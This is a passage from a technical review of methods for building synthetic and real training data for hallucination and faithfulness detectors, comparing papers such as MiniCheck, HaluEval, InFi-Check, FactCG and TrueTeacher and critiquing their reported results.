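The document-to-claim procedure needs new judgements from GPT-4 after every deletion. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Health Fact-Checking with LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, avoid this by collecting all the judgements in advance. GPT-4 summarises a document and splits the summary into facts. A language model then fills in a table with a row for each sentence of the document and a column for each fact, marking whether the sentence entails the fact.

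To make an example, a program joins a random share of the sentences into a new source and chooses a fact as the claim. The example is supported if at least one of those sentences is marked for that fact. The program can repeat this any number of times with almost no extra work.

The weak point is that the table records only what each sentence supports by itself:

| | The council voted to close the bridge. | Work on the Elm Street bridge will cost $4 million. |
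| --- | --- | --- |
| The council voted 7-2 on Tuesday to close the Elm Street bridge. | yes | no |
| Engineer Maria Ortiz said the work will take eight months and cost $4 million. | no | no |

The cost column contains no "yes", so the program would label that claim unsupported even with the whole item as the source. The researchers ran into this problem when they used their detector to look for hallucinations in 500 summaries. It flagged two claims that no single sentence seemed to support. One was a hallucination, but the other followed from several sentences together.

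They added the synthetic examples to two existing datasets and fine-tuned SciBERT, a small model pretrained on scientific papers. On PubHealth, a collection of health claims, the best settings raised F1 from 0.776 to 0.792 with 500 original training examples, from 0.792 to 0.806 with 1,000, and from 0.812 to 0.831 with 1,500. Each of these is the best result from ten sentence shares, and only 13 of the 30 settings beat the baseline. The best shares were 90%, 20% and 10%, with no apparent pattern. The gains were at most 0.019 and could well be due to chance.

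On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the gain looks larger. The abstract gives it as 0.049, though the reported F1 scores of 0.741 and 0.792 differ by 0.051. The higher score came from using all the sentences, with a precision of 0.666 and a recall of 0.979. But the test set has 216 supported claims and 122 unsupported ones, so a detector that labeled every claim as supported would have an F1 of 0.780. If supported claims are the positive class, as the figures suggest, the detector caught only about 13% of unsupported claims, down from about 46%, and its balanced accuracy fell from about 61% to 55%.

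The likely cause is that every fact comes from a summary of the document, so almost every example is labeled supported when all the sentences are present. Most of the examples labeled unsupported are probably facts that need several sentences, and those labels are wrong. A detector trained on such data learns to accept claims.

### Removing, replacing and blurring the key fact

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, make similar cuts to test question-answering models rather than detectors. Each question in their benchmark, PFaithBench, comes with one context that contains the answer and another that lacks it. A model should answer when given the first context and reply "I don't know" when given the second.

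Ortiz says the Elm Street work will cost $4 million. To make that answer to a question about the cost unsupported, one could end Ortiz's sentence after "eight months", replace the whole sentence with one about something else, or change the figure to "several million dollars". The last edit would probably make the hardest unsupported example for a detector, because the claim of $4 million is consistent with the vaguer text but doesn't follow from it.

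For questions that require several passages, a program replaces one of those passages with an irrelevant one. For the rest, the model Qwen3-32B rewrites the context, dropping or replacing any sentence that mentions the answer. Two postgraduate students then rejected rewrites that still contained enough evidence to answer the question. They kept 762 of 1,000 rewrites for SQuAD questions and 791 of 1,000 for questions whose contexts include made-up facts. No one checked the separate training examples this way, so perhaps a quarter of their SQuAD rewrites are mislabelled.

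Of 39 models, 35 were clearly more likely to answer when the context lacked the evidence than to refuse when it contained the evidence. A training experiment in the same paper is more relevant to detectors. In one run, all the contexts that contained the answer came from multi-passage questions, and all those that lacked it came from SQuAD. Llama-3.1-8B apparently learned to tell the datasets apart. It refused 62% of the answerable SQuAD questions and answered 63% of the unanswerable multi-passage ones. When the datasets were swapped, it refused 96% of the answerable multi-passage questions and answered 83% of the unanswerable SQuAD ones. When the training data paired each question with both a context that contained the answer and one that lacked it, all four error rates were at most 18%.

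### Pairing a claim with the wrong source

The easiest way to make unsupported examples is to have a program take a claim from one source and attach it to another. An item about Elm Street certainly doesn't support a claim about the melting point of copper, and no model has to write or check anything. But a detector can classify these examples correctly just by noticing that the claim and the source are about different subjects.

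*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) shows how easy swapped answers can be to detect. Sinha took a set of questions with accompanying documents and paired each document with the answer to a different question on a similar topic. Sinha then gave each answer a simple score that combined three measures of how well it fit the document: the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), the verdict of an NLI model, and the similarity of individual words. The scores of correct and swapped answers did not overlap. With a threshold meant to catch 95% of the swapped answers, the method flagged none of the correct ones.

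The same method flagged 88% of the correct responses on *RAGTruth*, where the errors are natural, and all of them on HaluEval. Sinha calls the HaluEval errors real, but *MiniCheck* leaves that dataset out because its creators prompted a model to make the errors. So constructed errors aren't always easy to spot, and the problem lies with swapping. A different method, using GPT-4o-mini as a judge, caught 67% of the HaluEval errors and flagged only 7% of the correct answers.

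The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of topic, since an NLI model also contributed to the score, and Sinha did not train a detector on swapped answers. Still, if such a crude score separates the two classes perfectly, a detector could bring its training loss close to zero without comparing any details. Pairing a claim with another chunk of its own article, as in the document-to-claim procedure, is better because the topic stays the same, but someone has to check the label because the other chunk may support the claim.

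### Shortened answers and clipped inputs

A developer can also cut part of the answer instead of the source. For example, if a user asks how long the Elm Street work will take and what it will cost, and the model replies "Eight months", the reply omits the cost but asserts nothing false. *MiniCheck* would treat it as supported, because a claim that keeps only some of the facts in a supported claim is still labeled supported. But PFaithBench counts "I don't know" as a faithfulness error if the context contains the answer, even though that reply makes no claim about the work.

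Either definition can work, but a training set has to use one consistently. A detector that should flag omissions also needs the question as input, because the source doesn't show what the user asked. Without the question, negatives made by shortening good answers will mostly train it to flag short ones. Some cuts do create false statements. For example, when a source reports that the council voted to close the bridge only if the state pays, an answer that drops the condition is unsupported under either definition.

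Other cuts happen by accident. Many models read a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the software often discards the rest. If the discarded text contains the evidence for a supported claim, the model trains on a source without that evidence, still labeled "supported". *MiniCheck* deletes evidence on purpose and rechecks the label, but nobody rechecks it after an accidental cut. *MiniCheck* notes that most training examples in *DocNLI* are too long for small models. PubHealth documents average 511 words and SciBERT reads at most 512 tokens, so the health detector probably lost the end of many of them.

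Clipping is worse for pairs that differ only near the end, because they become identical inputs with opposite labels. A detector can then do no better than output 0.5 for both, at a loss of 0.69 each. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, measured how often this happens, though in preference data rather than faithfulness data. Each pair was one conversation with two final replies, one of which a person had preferred. At a limit of 384 tokens, 649 of 8,000 pairs (8.1%) were identical, 615 because clipping had removed the differing replies and 34 because they were already duplicates. The scoring rule counted all 649 as mistakes, so a classifier that was right on 61.5% of the remaining pairs scored only 56.5% overall.

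Kirin recommends counting identical inputs, which takes almost no effort, and keeping the end of the text instead of the beginning. Keeping the end helps with conversations, but the evidence in a source can be anywhere. The main *MiniCheck* model instead reads long sources in chunks of about 500 words. No synthetic training document is longer than 493 words, so those examples stay whole. At test time, a chunk boundary can still separate two sentences that support a claim only when read together.

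## Unsupported examples written by a language model

A language model can write fluent contradictions and unsupported details on request, whereas removing evidence from the source never produces contradictions and substituting words often produces nonsense. A developer can ask the model for a wrong answer, have it rewrite an existing answer, or have it write a claim from a chain of linked facts and then break the chain in the source.

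### Asking for a wrong answer

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, had ChatGPT write 30,000 unsupported examples, 10,000 each for question answering, dialogue and news summaries. They built the collection to test language models, but others have since trained detectors on it. The question-answering part starts from questions, passages and correct answers in an existing dataset, HotpotQA. Li and colleagues call their procedure sampling-then-filtering:

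1. ChatGPT receives the passage, the question and the right answer, with an instruction to write an answer that sounds plausible but is wrong. The instruction describes four ways to go wrong, gives examples of each, and allows the wrong answer about five more words than the right one.
2. ChatGPT writes another wrong answer after receiving the instruction piece by piece in a conversation. The researchers expected the two formats to produce different errors.
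3. In a new prompt, ChatGPT has to pick the correct answer from a pair. The worked examples in this prompt pair a right answer with a wrong one, but the real pair consists of the two wrong answers. ChatGPT's choice, presumably the more plausible of the two, goes into the dataset.

Suppose the question is what the Elm Street work will cost. The four patterns might give these answers:

| Pattern | Possible wrong answer |
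| --- | --- |
| Contradicts the passage | $9 million |
| Misunderstands the question | Eight months |
| Too general or too specific | Several million dollars |
| Faulty inference | $32 million, at $4 million a month for eight months |

"Several million dollars" is a poor answer, but the news item supports it. A detector trained on such examples learns to reject supported statements, so anyone who reuses the data to train a faithfulness detector should drop or relabel these examples.

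The filter probably makes wrong labels more common. If one of the two candidates happens to be correct, ChatGPT is likely to choose it, and no later step checks that the chosen answer is wrong. But the filter also removes blatant errors. ChatGPT could tell right from wrong in only 62.6% of the question-answering examples and 58.5% of the summaries, where guessing would give about 50%. Li and colleagues suspect that the wrong answers look very similar to the right ones, though mislabelled examples would also lower the score. A detector trained on this data may learn to recognise ChatGPT's style, because ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers but not the right ones.

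### Rewriting an existing answer

*Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses* (Zhang, Gangal and colleagues, 2024) starts from existing chatbot responses, because a detector will have to check that kind of text. GPT-4 rewrites each response twice, once to make it faithful and once to add a hallucination. To add a hallucination, it might change "Ortiz expects the work to take eight months" to "Ortiz, who has managed several bridge closures, expects the work to take eight months". The prompt doesn't name types of error, because the researchers wanted GPT-4 to produce a wider range than it would from a fixed list.

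They trained a detector with 223 million parameters on rewrites of 2,000 responses and tested it on 312 human-labelled responses. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported responses, was 0.762. The same model trained on HaluEval's dialogue errors reached 0.702, and a method that prompts GPT-4 as a judge reached 0.608. On BEGIN, a dialogue dataset with three labels, the lead over an older way of constructing errors was much smaller, 0.473 to 0.459. Each rewrite cost less than a cent, while a human label cost 20 cents.

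GPT-4 was better at adding errors than at removing them. The researchers checked 100 chatbot responses and their rewrites by hand. Only 5% of the "hallucinated" rewrites were still faithful, but only 51% of the "faithful" rewrites were faithful, up from 41% of the original responses. GPT-4 had repaired 11 of the 59 faulty responses and introduced errors into one of the 41 faithful ones. About half of the examples labelled as supported were therefore unsupported. The detector could still learn from the data because errors were about twice as common in the examples labelled as unsupported as in those labelled as supported.

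The faithful rewrites were still useful. When the researchers instead used the chatbot's original responses as the supported class, macro-F1 fell to 0.683. The originals contained somewhat more errors, which may explain part of the drop. Another possible reason is that GPT-4 had rewritten only the unsupported examples in this setup, so its phrasing revealed the label.

### Errors of named types

The alternative is to tell the model which error to make. FAVA, by Abhika Mishra and co-authors (2024), has a language model insert errors of six types into correct passages. *InFi-Check* also uses six types, adapted from a 2021 benchmark of summarization errors called FRANK, and divides them into nine strategies. Applied to a short summary of the Elm Street item, they might produce the following:

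| Error type | Strategy | Possible result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicate | Swap the relation | The council voted to reopen the Elm Street bridge. |
| Predicate | Turn a prediction into a fact | The work took eight months and cost $4 million. |
| Entity | Swap entities | Maria Ortiz voted to close the Elm Street bridge. |
| Entity | Compress a phrase | The council voted to close Elm Street. |
| Circumstance | Swap a time, place or amount | The council voted on Monday to close the bridge. |
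| Co-reference | Swap pronouns | The council voted to close the bridge. They said the work will cost $4 million. |
| Co-reference | Merge sentences | The council voted to close the bridge and put the cost at $4 million. |
| Discourse link | Reverse the order or the cause | The council will vote on closing the bridge after the eight months of work. |
| Extrinsic | Add outside information | Maria Ortiz, who designed the bridge, said the work will cost $4 million. |

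FactCC's edits could not produce several of these errors, especially the merged sentences and the reversed order. The FRANK types covered about 99% of the errors in 2,250 machine-written summaries. This coverage is less impressive because the extrinsic type includes anything that isn't in the source.

The pipeline begins with a news or Wikipedia article of 300 to 1,000 words. GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 summarises it, another model finds the article sentences that support each summary sentence, and three models vote on whether the support is sufficient. A model rewrites any summary sentence that fails. GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet then receives one strategy for introducing an error, analyses a sentence, changes it and explains the change. The training data includes the explanation, the evidence and the original sentence. The detector, InFi-Checker, must check a text sentence by sentence and write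 out the evidence, the error type, the reason and a correction.

The training set has 15,660 examples, 22% of which have no inserted error. In a human check of 100 examples, 78 had no problem. Three contained a true sentence that was marked as wrong, and 11 had a flaw in a sentence that was supposed to be supported. Problems were more common in the supposedly supported text, as they were in the rewritten chatbot responses.

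The researchers fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models. The table shows results for the better one, built on Qwen3-8B. The first two columns give balanced accuracy on 519 held-out constructed examples, for classifying the error type (or "no error") and for detecting only whether there is an error. The last column gives the average macro-F1 on six human-labelled datasets. All figures are percentages.

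| Detector | Constructed errors, naming the type | Constructed errors, yes or no | Human-labelled datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InFi-Checker | 92.3 | 93.5 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4o | 64.7 | 90.0 | 78.0 |
| o3 | 60.8 | 87.3 | 84.8 |
| 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck | not applicable | 68.4 | 81.4 |

InFi-Checker's lead over GPT-4o shrinks from almost 28 points to between three and four when the detectors only have to give a yes-or-no answer. Most of the larger lead therefore comes from InFi-Checker's training on the categories, which GPT-4o was shown in at most one example. On the human-labelled datasets, o3 scored slightly higher than InFi-Checker.

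Classifying natural errors by type was much harder. InFi-Checker correctly classified all of the constructed co-reference errors and 97% of the constructed extrinsic errors. For the errors that human annotators had marked in FRANK, it correctly classified only 24% of the co-reference errors and 11% of the extrinsic errors. The FRANK figures are somewhat too low because a summary can contain several errors and the detector tends to report only one, but that alone is unlikely to explain gaps of more than 70 points.

 

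Training on constructed errors can make a model worse at the real task. In a further experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the same examples but with only yes-or-no labels. Balanced accuracy on constructed errors rose from 51.2% to 82.7%, but average macro-F1 on the six human-labelled datasets fell from 73.6% to 69.9%. The version that also learned to produce evidence, error types, reasons and corrections reached the 83.7% in the table.

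### Breaking a chain of linked facts

Synthetic data can also contain too many claims that can be verified from a single fact, and Lei and colleagues build multi-step claims from graphs to fix this. They counted how many linked facts a reader must combine to verify a claim. In the document-to-claim half of the *MiniCheck* data, 71% of supported claims needed only one, compared with 43% to 51% in the real responses of *RAGTruth*, depending on the task.

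Their procedure works as follows:

1. GPT-4o lists pairs of connected entities in the document and describes each connection. For the Elm Street item, the list could include council–bridge (voted to close it), bridge–work (the work is on the bridge) and work–$4 million (its cost).
2. A program selects a chain of three or four connections, such as council–bridge–work–$4 million.
3. GPT-4o writes a short claim that mentions every entity in the chain: "The council voted to close the Elm Street bridge for work that will cost $4 million." With the original document, this is a supported example.
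4. The program picks one connection at random, and GPT-4o removes it from the document with as few changes as possible. If it removes the cost, the second sentence becomes "Engineer Maria Ortiz said the work will take eight months", and the claim is now unsupported.

The language model writes the claim, but the error comes from changing the source, as in *MiniCheck*. Unlike in *MiniCheck*, no model judges whether the shortened document still supports the claim. Lei and colleagues consider this an advantage because the labels don't depend on a judge's accuracy, but failed removals also go undetected. If a later sentence in the item mentioned "the $4 million project", the claim would still have support and the label would be wrong.

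This procedure produced 2,068 examples. The researchers made another 14,646 from two question-answering datasets whose questions require several facts, by turning each question and answer into a statement. They added everything to the *MiniCheck* training data and trained three small models with and without the additions. The table gives average balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, in percent:

| Base model | Tuned thresholds, without | Tuned thresholds, with | Threshold 0.5, without | Threshold 0.5, with |
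| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 74.4 | 75.4 | 73.5 | 73.4 |
| DeBERTa | 74.1 | 77.2 | 73.1 | 75.6 |
| Flan-T5 | 75.5 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

GPT-4o scored 75.9%. FactCG-DBT, the DeBERTa version, beat it only when the researchers used validation data to choose a separate threshold for each of the eleven datasets. With a single threshold of 0.5, the new examples helped DeBERTa and made almost no difference to the other two models. The researchers ran each experiment once, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

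They also tested whether the detectors combine facts. They took claims that need at least two sentences of evidence and deleted enough of it that no known set of supporting sentences remained complete. A detector passes on a claim only if it accepts the claim with the full document and rejects it after the deletion. FactCG-DBT passed on 33.9% of the claims, against 26.5% for the same model trained without the new data. Of the claims it accepted with the full document, it still accepted 55% after the deletion. Some of those may have had support that the annotators missed, but the detector evidently often accepts a claim on partial evidence.

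### One pipeline from start to finish

*From Detection to Diagnosis* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Hallucination Diagnosis Generator, which combines most of these techniques. The generator starts from 4,500 Wikipedia articles and needs no existing questions or answers.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite writes a task for each text: a summary, a logic question or a mathematical problem. Qwen3-32B then answers it, writing out its reasoning if the task is logical or mathematical. For the Elm Street item, the task might be to calculate the monthly cost, and the answer would be $4 million divided by eight months, or $500,000.

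**Changes.** The pipeline then alters the source or the answer:

| Change | Elm Street example | Intended effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add text to the source | A sentence about a $9 million road budget | Makes the right fact harder to find |
| Delete text from the source | The cost disappears | Removes the support |
| Replace a detail in a summary | "$4 million" becomes "$9 million" | Adds a factual error |
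| Alter a reasoning step | "The work takes five months, so it costs $800,000 a month" | Adds an error that carries through to the result |
| Blur a figure in a summary | "$4 million" becomes "several million dollars" | Makes the summary less exact |

The last change raises the same problem as HaluEval's overly general answers. In an example from Liu and colleagues, "3,900 people" becomes "nearly 4,000 people". They call the result not strictly faithful, but most readers would accept it as supported.

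**Checking and annotation.** A language model scores each example for clarity and fluency, and four models jointly check the label. Qwen3-32B then marks the unsupported sentences, estimates the difficulty and writes an explanation. The finished set has 18,453 examples, about a third of them unsupported.

**Training.** The detector, HDM-4B-RL, starts as Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. It has to return a verdict, an explanation, a list of unsupported passages and a corrected answer. Liu and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning with a method called GRPO. The model writes several reports on the same example, and training makes the reports that score above the group's average more likely. The score is

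R = R_struct + 0.5 R_acc + 0.5 R_loc

R_struct rewards a complete report in the right format, and R_acc is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. R_loc measures how well the listed passages P match the sentences G that are marked as unsupported:

R_loc = (1/|G|) Σ_{p∈P} max_{g∈G} score(p, g)

If one of the two texts contains the other, the score is the shorter length divided by the longer. Otherwise it is 0. Quoting a whole faulty sentence scores 1, and quoting half of it scores 0.5. The formula does not penalize listing extra sentences, and R does not check whether the explanation or the correction is right.

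The results are macro-F1 in percent. All models except Lynx and MiniCheck are general-purpose models, apart from HDM-4B-RL itself.

| Model | HaluEval | RAGTruth | FinanceBench | DROP | CovidQA | PubMedQA | SummEval | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HDM-4B-RL | 84.0 | 68.5 | 84.5 | 74.4 | 92.5 | 77.8 | 75.9 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.2 | 61.3 | 83.0 | 76.2 | 87.6 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
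| Lynx-8B | 87.0 | 60.3 | 74.3 | 64.8 | 97.7 | 88.4 | 68.4 | 77.3 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 79.7 | 53.1 | 50.4 | 64.8 | 88.1 | 64.8 | 78.6 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | 62.6 | 60.8 | 66.9 | 90.8 | 88.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.6 | 69.4 | 86.6 | 80.1 | 93.0 | 87.1 | 78.2 | 81.7 |
| o4-mini | 83.2 | 71.9 | 88.9 | 76.3 | 94.2 | 86.0 | 77.9 | 82.6 |

Training raised Qwen3-4B's average by 2.9 points. Most of the gain came from HaluEval, RAGTruth and CovidQA, while scores on DROP and SummEval fell slightly. The seven-point gain on RAGTruth is the most encouraging, since that dataset's errors are natural. Letting the untrained Qwen3-4B reason before answering raised its average by more, from 64.9% to 76.7%. Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that the trained model, HDM-4B-RL, beats earlier detectors on HaluEval, but Lynx-8B scores three points higher there. HDM-4B-RL does lead the specialised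 detectors on FinanceBench, DROP and the average. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the injected errors, is still the better detector, but it takes about 2.2 times as long to run.

### How prompted errors differ from real ones

Errors that a model is prompted to write tend to differ in their mix of types from those models make unprompted. Zhang and colleagues sorted errors from several sources into six categories. New entities accounted for 5% of a chatbot's own errors, 16% of those GPT-4 added when rewriting responses, and 37% of those in HaluEval. GPT-4's errors were the closest match to the chatbot's overall, but 31% of the chatbot's errors fitted none of the named patterns, compared with 5% of GPT-4's. Naming the error types in the prompt guarantees some variety, but the developer then sets the proportions. Only 12% of the errors inserted in the *InFi-Check* training data add outside information,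 whereas Goyal and Durrett found that 60% of one summarizer's errors on XSum did.

A detector can also overfit to the model that wrote its training errors. *InFi-Check* tested for this by having DeepSeek-V3.2 write a new set of test errors with the same nine strategies. InFi-Checker's balanced accuracy fell from 92.3% to 81.5%. GPT-4o's fell even further, from 64.7% to 44.2%, so the new errors were probably harder to classify in general, and DeepSeek's phrasing can explain only part of InFi-Checker's drop. The Llama-based version did especially badly on entity errors, going from 19 correct out of 21 to 8.

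Getting a model to make convincing errors can take effort. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, revised their prompts over four to six rounds, adding definitions and length limits and telling the model that the data would improve detection systems. They then compared the prompted errors with errors from activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations instead of asking it to err. In the simplest version, the researchers average the activations for 128 unfaithful responses and subtract the average for 128 faithful ones to get a vector v. As the model writes, they replace its activations h with h + λv, where λ sets the strength of the steering. The researchers still prompt the model for an answer that the source supports.

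For the comparison, they replaced the real unfaithful responses in the *RAGTruth* training data with synthetic ones from OLMo-2-7B. They trained a Mistral-7B detector on the original data and on each synthetic version, then tested it on real responses. The AUROC was 0.768 with the original errors, 0.620 with prompted errors and 0.697 with steered errors at the best of 28 settings. Reporting the best setting overstates how well steering works, but 19 of the 28 did better than prompting. In both synthetic versions, one model wrote all the unfaithful responses and other models wrote the faithful ones, so the detector could learn to tell the models apart, which may have lowered its scores.

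Steering settings that produced more unfaithful responses tended to produce worse detectors. An LLM judge rated the responses from 1 to 5, with 5 for answers that contradict the source or invent major claims, and these ratings had a correlation of −0.57 with AUROC. Training on blatant errors may do little to help a detector catch subtle ones. But stronger steering also made the text less coherent, and coherence had a correlation of 0.60 with AUROC, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

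Stronger steering also made the responses more alike. Deshpande and colleagues measured diversity by compressing each set of responses, since repetitive text compresses better, and found that it fell in seven of eight combinations of model and type of bad behaviour. The evidence that this loss harms detectors of unfaithful output is weaker. A score that combined the judge's rating with coherence had almost no correlation with AUROC (−0.05). Adding diversity to the score raised the correlation to between 0.10 and 0.27, depending on the measure, which is not statistically significant with 28 runs. When the researchers steered only one layer at a time, the three-part score correlated much more strongly with AUROC (0.62 to 0.65 over 24 runs). They recommend this score for choosing λ, although in the main experiment coherence alone was the better guide for unfaithfulness.

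## Training examples taken from real model outputs

Deshpande and colleagues trained their best detector on the original responses in *RAGTruth*, which contain errors that models made without being prompted to. People or a stronger model can find such errors in ordinary outputs. A developer can also get more errors by withholding the evidence from the model that generates the responses.

### Ordinary tasks, labelled by people

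For *RAGTruth*, researchers gave the same 2,965 prompts to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama-2, which produced 17,790 responses. The prompts cover three tasks:

- answering 989 everyday questions from three retrieved passages each
- describing 1,033 restaurants and nightlife venues from a structured record (parking, reservations and so on) and up to three customer reviews
- summarising 943 news articles

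Nothing in the prompts encourages mistakes, and the one for venues even tells the model not to make up information. Annotators then marked the unsupported words in each response and sorted them into four types:

| Type | Source | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evident conflict | Most of the 500 injured people went to Kathmandu by road. | The team airlifted them there. |
| Subtle conflict | The restaurant is always crowded, so finding a table is a hassle. | The restaurant is in a crowded area. |
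| Evident baseless information | The couple divorced in 1968. | They divorced in 1968 but later reconciled. |
| Subtle baseless information | The recipe says to stir in onions. | The recipe says to stir in cooked onions. |

The main attraction of natural errors is that they include ones a developer writing errors on purpose would probably not think of, such as the cooked onions or the crowded area. Baseless information was also much more common than conflict, especially in answers to questions, so a training set made mostly of contradictions would overemphasize conflict for these tasks.

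Using real outputs gives developers less control over which errors appear in the training data. Annotators found an error in 68.6% of the venue descriptions but in only about 30% of the answers and summaries, and the descriptions account for 65% of all marked passages. Many of these passages were marked because models often treat an empty field in the record as a "no", which the annotation rules count as baseless. This accounts for 209 of the 354 passages marked in GPT-4's descriptions. The annotators tagged such cases separately, so a developer whose sources contain no such records can drop them. They also tagged details that may be true but aren't in the source, which make up 13.5% of the marked passages.

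Coverage is also narrow. All the text is in English, and the researchers chose everyday questions and a few record fields to make annotation easier. The annotators still missed many errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that a refined set of annotations marks errors in 676 responses where the original annotators had marked none. The most common newly marked errors were generalisations that went further than the source.

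### Detectors trained on *RAGTruth*

Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned on most of the data, had an F1 of 78.7% for finding faulty responses to 450 held-out prompts, compared with 63.4% for a prompted GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4-turbo found nearly all the faulty responses, but fewer than half of the responses it flagged were faulty. The fine-tuned detector's F1 was much higher on venue descriptions (88.1%) than on answers (68.2%) or summaries (59.1%).

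Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained the same base model with a cheaper method that updates only a small set of added weights. These are their results on the 2,700 test responses:

| | Annotators marked an error | Annotators marked none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detector flagged the response | 740 | 176 |
| Detector did not flag it | 203 | 1,581 |

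Precision is 740/916, or 80.8%, and recall is 740/943, or 78.5%, for an F1 of 79.6%. This was the best of five training runs that differed only in their random seed. Three others scored between 77.5% and 79.3%, and one failed to produce usable output. The four usable runs averaged 78.75%, almost exactly the 2024 figure. A 7-billion-parameter version averaged 74.8% over its four usable runs, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance.

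The 176 false alarms matter because Mulakkayala and colleagues passed every flagged response to a repair step, which splits the response into claims and deletes or rewrites any that a second model rejects. This step changed 83.5% of the responses in which annotators had found nothing wrong.

In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) fed the source and the response to a small open model that wrote neither, and recorded its internal activations, such as how much attention each part of the model gave to the source. A set of conventional classifiers then predicted from these measurements whether the response was faulty. They trained one version of the detector on five datasets and another on *RAGTruth* alone. The table gives AUROC for each model that wrote responses, with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 as the small open model. The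 last column is the AUROC of a rule that flags every venue description and nothing else, calculated from the error counts for the whole corpus.

| Response written by | Share with an error | Trained on five datasets | Trained on *RAGTruth* only | Flag every venue description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 13.7% | 0.831 | 0.849 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.5% | 0.810 | 0.837 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.9% | 0.813 | 0.814 | 0.71 |
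| Llama-2-7B | 61.8% | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-13B | 56.6% | 0.805 | 0.843 | 0.77 |
| Llama-2-70B | 47.0% | 0.803 | 0.828 | 0.76 |

The scores are very similar across the six models, although the GPT models err far less often than the others. Singh and colleagues conclude that the detector isn't picking up the quirks of any one model. That is plausible, but all six models wrote training responses, so the scores don't measure how well the detector would do on a model it wasn't trained on.

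The last column is there because *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that the venue rule did almost as well as *ReDeEP* (2024), a well-known detector that reads the activations of the model writing the response. On the test responses of Llama-2-7B, the rule got an AUROC of 0.712 and *ReDeEP* got 0.733. On venue descriptions alone, *ReDeEP* got 0.395, which is worse than guessing. Singh and colleagues clearly beat the venue rule, but their margin of 0.07 to 0.16 is much smaller than their margin over the 0.5 expected from guessing.

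Two details of Singh and colleagues' set-up make it risky to compare other results with theirs. They cut every source to 1,200 characters in training, which is shorter than the average source in *RAGTruth*, so the detector often learned from responses whose evidence it couldn't see. They also trained the specialist version on 10,563 responses, which is exactly 70% of the official training set but not a multiple of six, the number of responses per prompt. They therefore seem to have split the data by response rather than by prompt, which would put the same source in both training and test data. On the ten datasets of LLM-AggreFact, which they kept out of training, the version trained on five datasets had a balanced accuracy of 67% to 70%, depending on the reader, compared with 75% for the small *MiniCheck* model. Singh and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the shortened sources.

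### Outputs labelled by a stronger model

Replacing the annotators with a model makes much larger collections possible. In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned five sizes of T5 to write summaries and ran all five on CNN/DailyMail news articles. The 540-billion-parameter model FLAN-PaLM then judged whether the article supported each summary. This produced 1.4 million examples, and no human had to write summaries or labels for these articles.

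Using summarization models of several sizes restores some control over the number of errors. FLAN-PaLM labeled 68% of the smallest model's summaries as unsupported, but only 14% of the largest model's. The summarizers were also somewhat unusual because Gekhman and colleagues trained them on XSum, and they probably learned to add material from its unfaithful reference summaries.

Adding these examples to ANLI raised the average AUROC of an 11-billion-parameter detector from 82.7% to 87.8% on five human-labelled sets of summaries. FLAN-PaLM itself, about 50 times larger, scored 84.9%.

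Gekhman and colleagues also compared their data with constructed errors. They took 100,000 examples from each method, half of them supported and all based on CNN/DailyMail articles, and added each set to ANLI. FactEdit, like Falsesum, masks parts of a reference summary and has a model fill them in. The table gives average AUROC in percent for the 11-billion-parameter detector.

| Added to ANLI | CNN/DailyMail test sets | XSum test sets |
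| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| FactCC | 84.2 | 81.3 |
| *DocNLI* | 80.6 | 82.0 |
| FactEdit | 83.0 | 74.0 |
| Falsesum | 87.8 | 75.4 |
| *TrueTeacher* | 87.9 | 86.0 |

Training on Falsesum works as well as training on real outputs when the detector is tested on the articles Falsesum came from, but on XSum it makes the detector almost ten points worse than using no extra data. Gekhman and colleagues treat the XSum results as a test on unfamiliar material. That material is less unfamiliar to a detector trained on their own data, because the summarizers that produced the data were trained on XSum. The detector had already seen summaries in that style, though not the articles themselves.

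Their most useful experiment separates the effect of real outputs from the effect of better labels. With Falsesum's own summaries and labels, the detector averaged 80.8% across the test sets. When FLAN-PaLM relabelled the same summaries, the average rose to 85.3%. Real model summaries scored 85.5% with labels deliberately made as inaccurate as Falsesum's, and 86.4% with FLAN-PaLM's labels. Once the labels were good, switching to real outputs added only about one point, though it added three for a much smaller detector. Much of the problem with constructed errors in 2023 was evidently mislabelling, since many of the summaries labelled as unfaithful were in fact faithful.

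FLAN-PaLM mislabels some summaries, mostly by marking unsupported ones as supported. The method also takes a great deal of computation, though it is far cheaper than paying people to read 1.4 million summaries. It can be used in languages other than English. In a second experiment, training on 100,000 examples in four languages improved a multilingual detector in 35 of the 45 languages tested.
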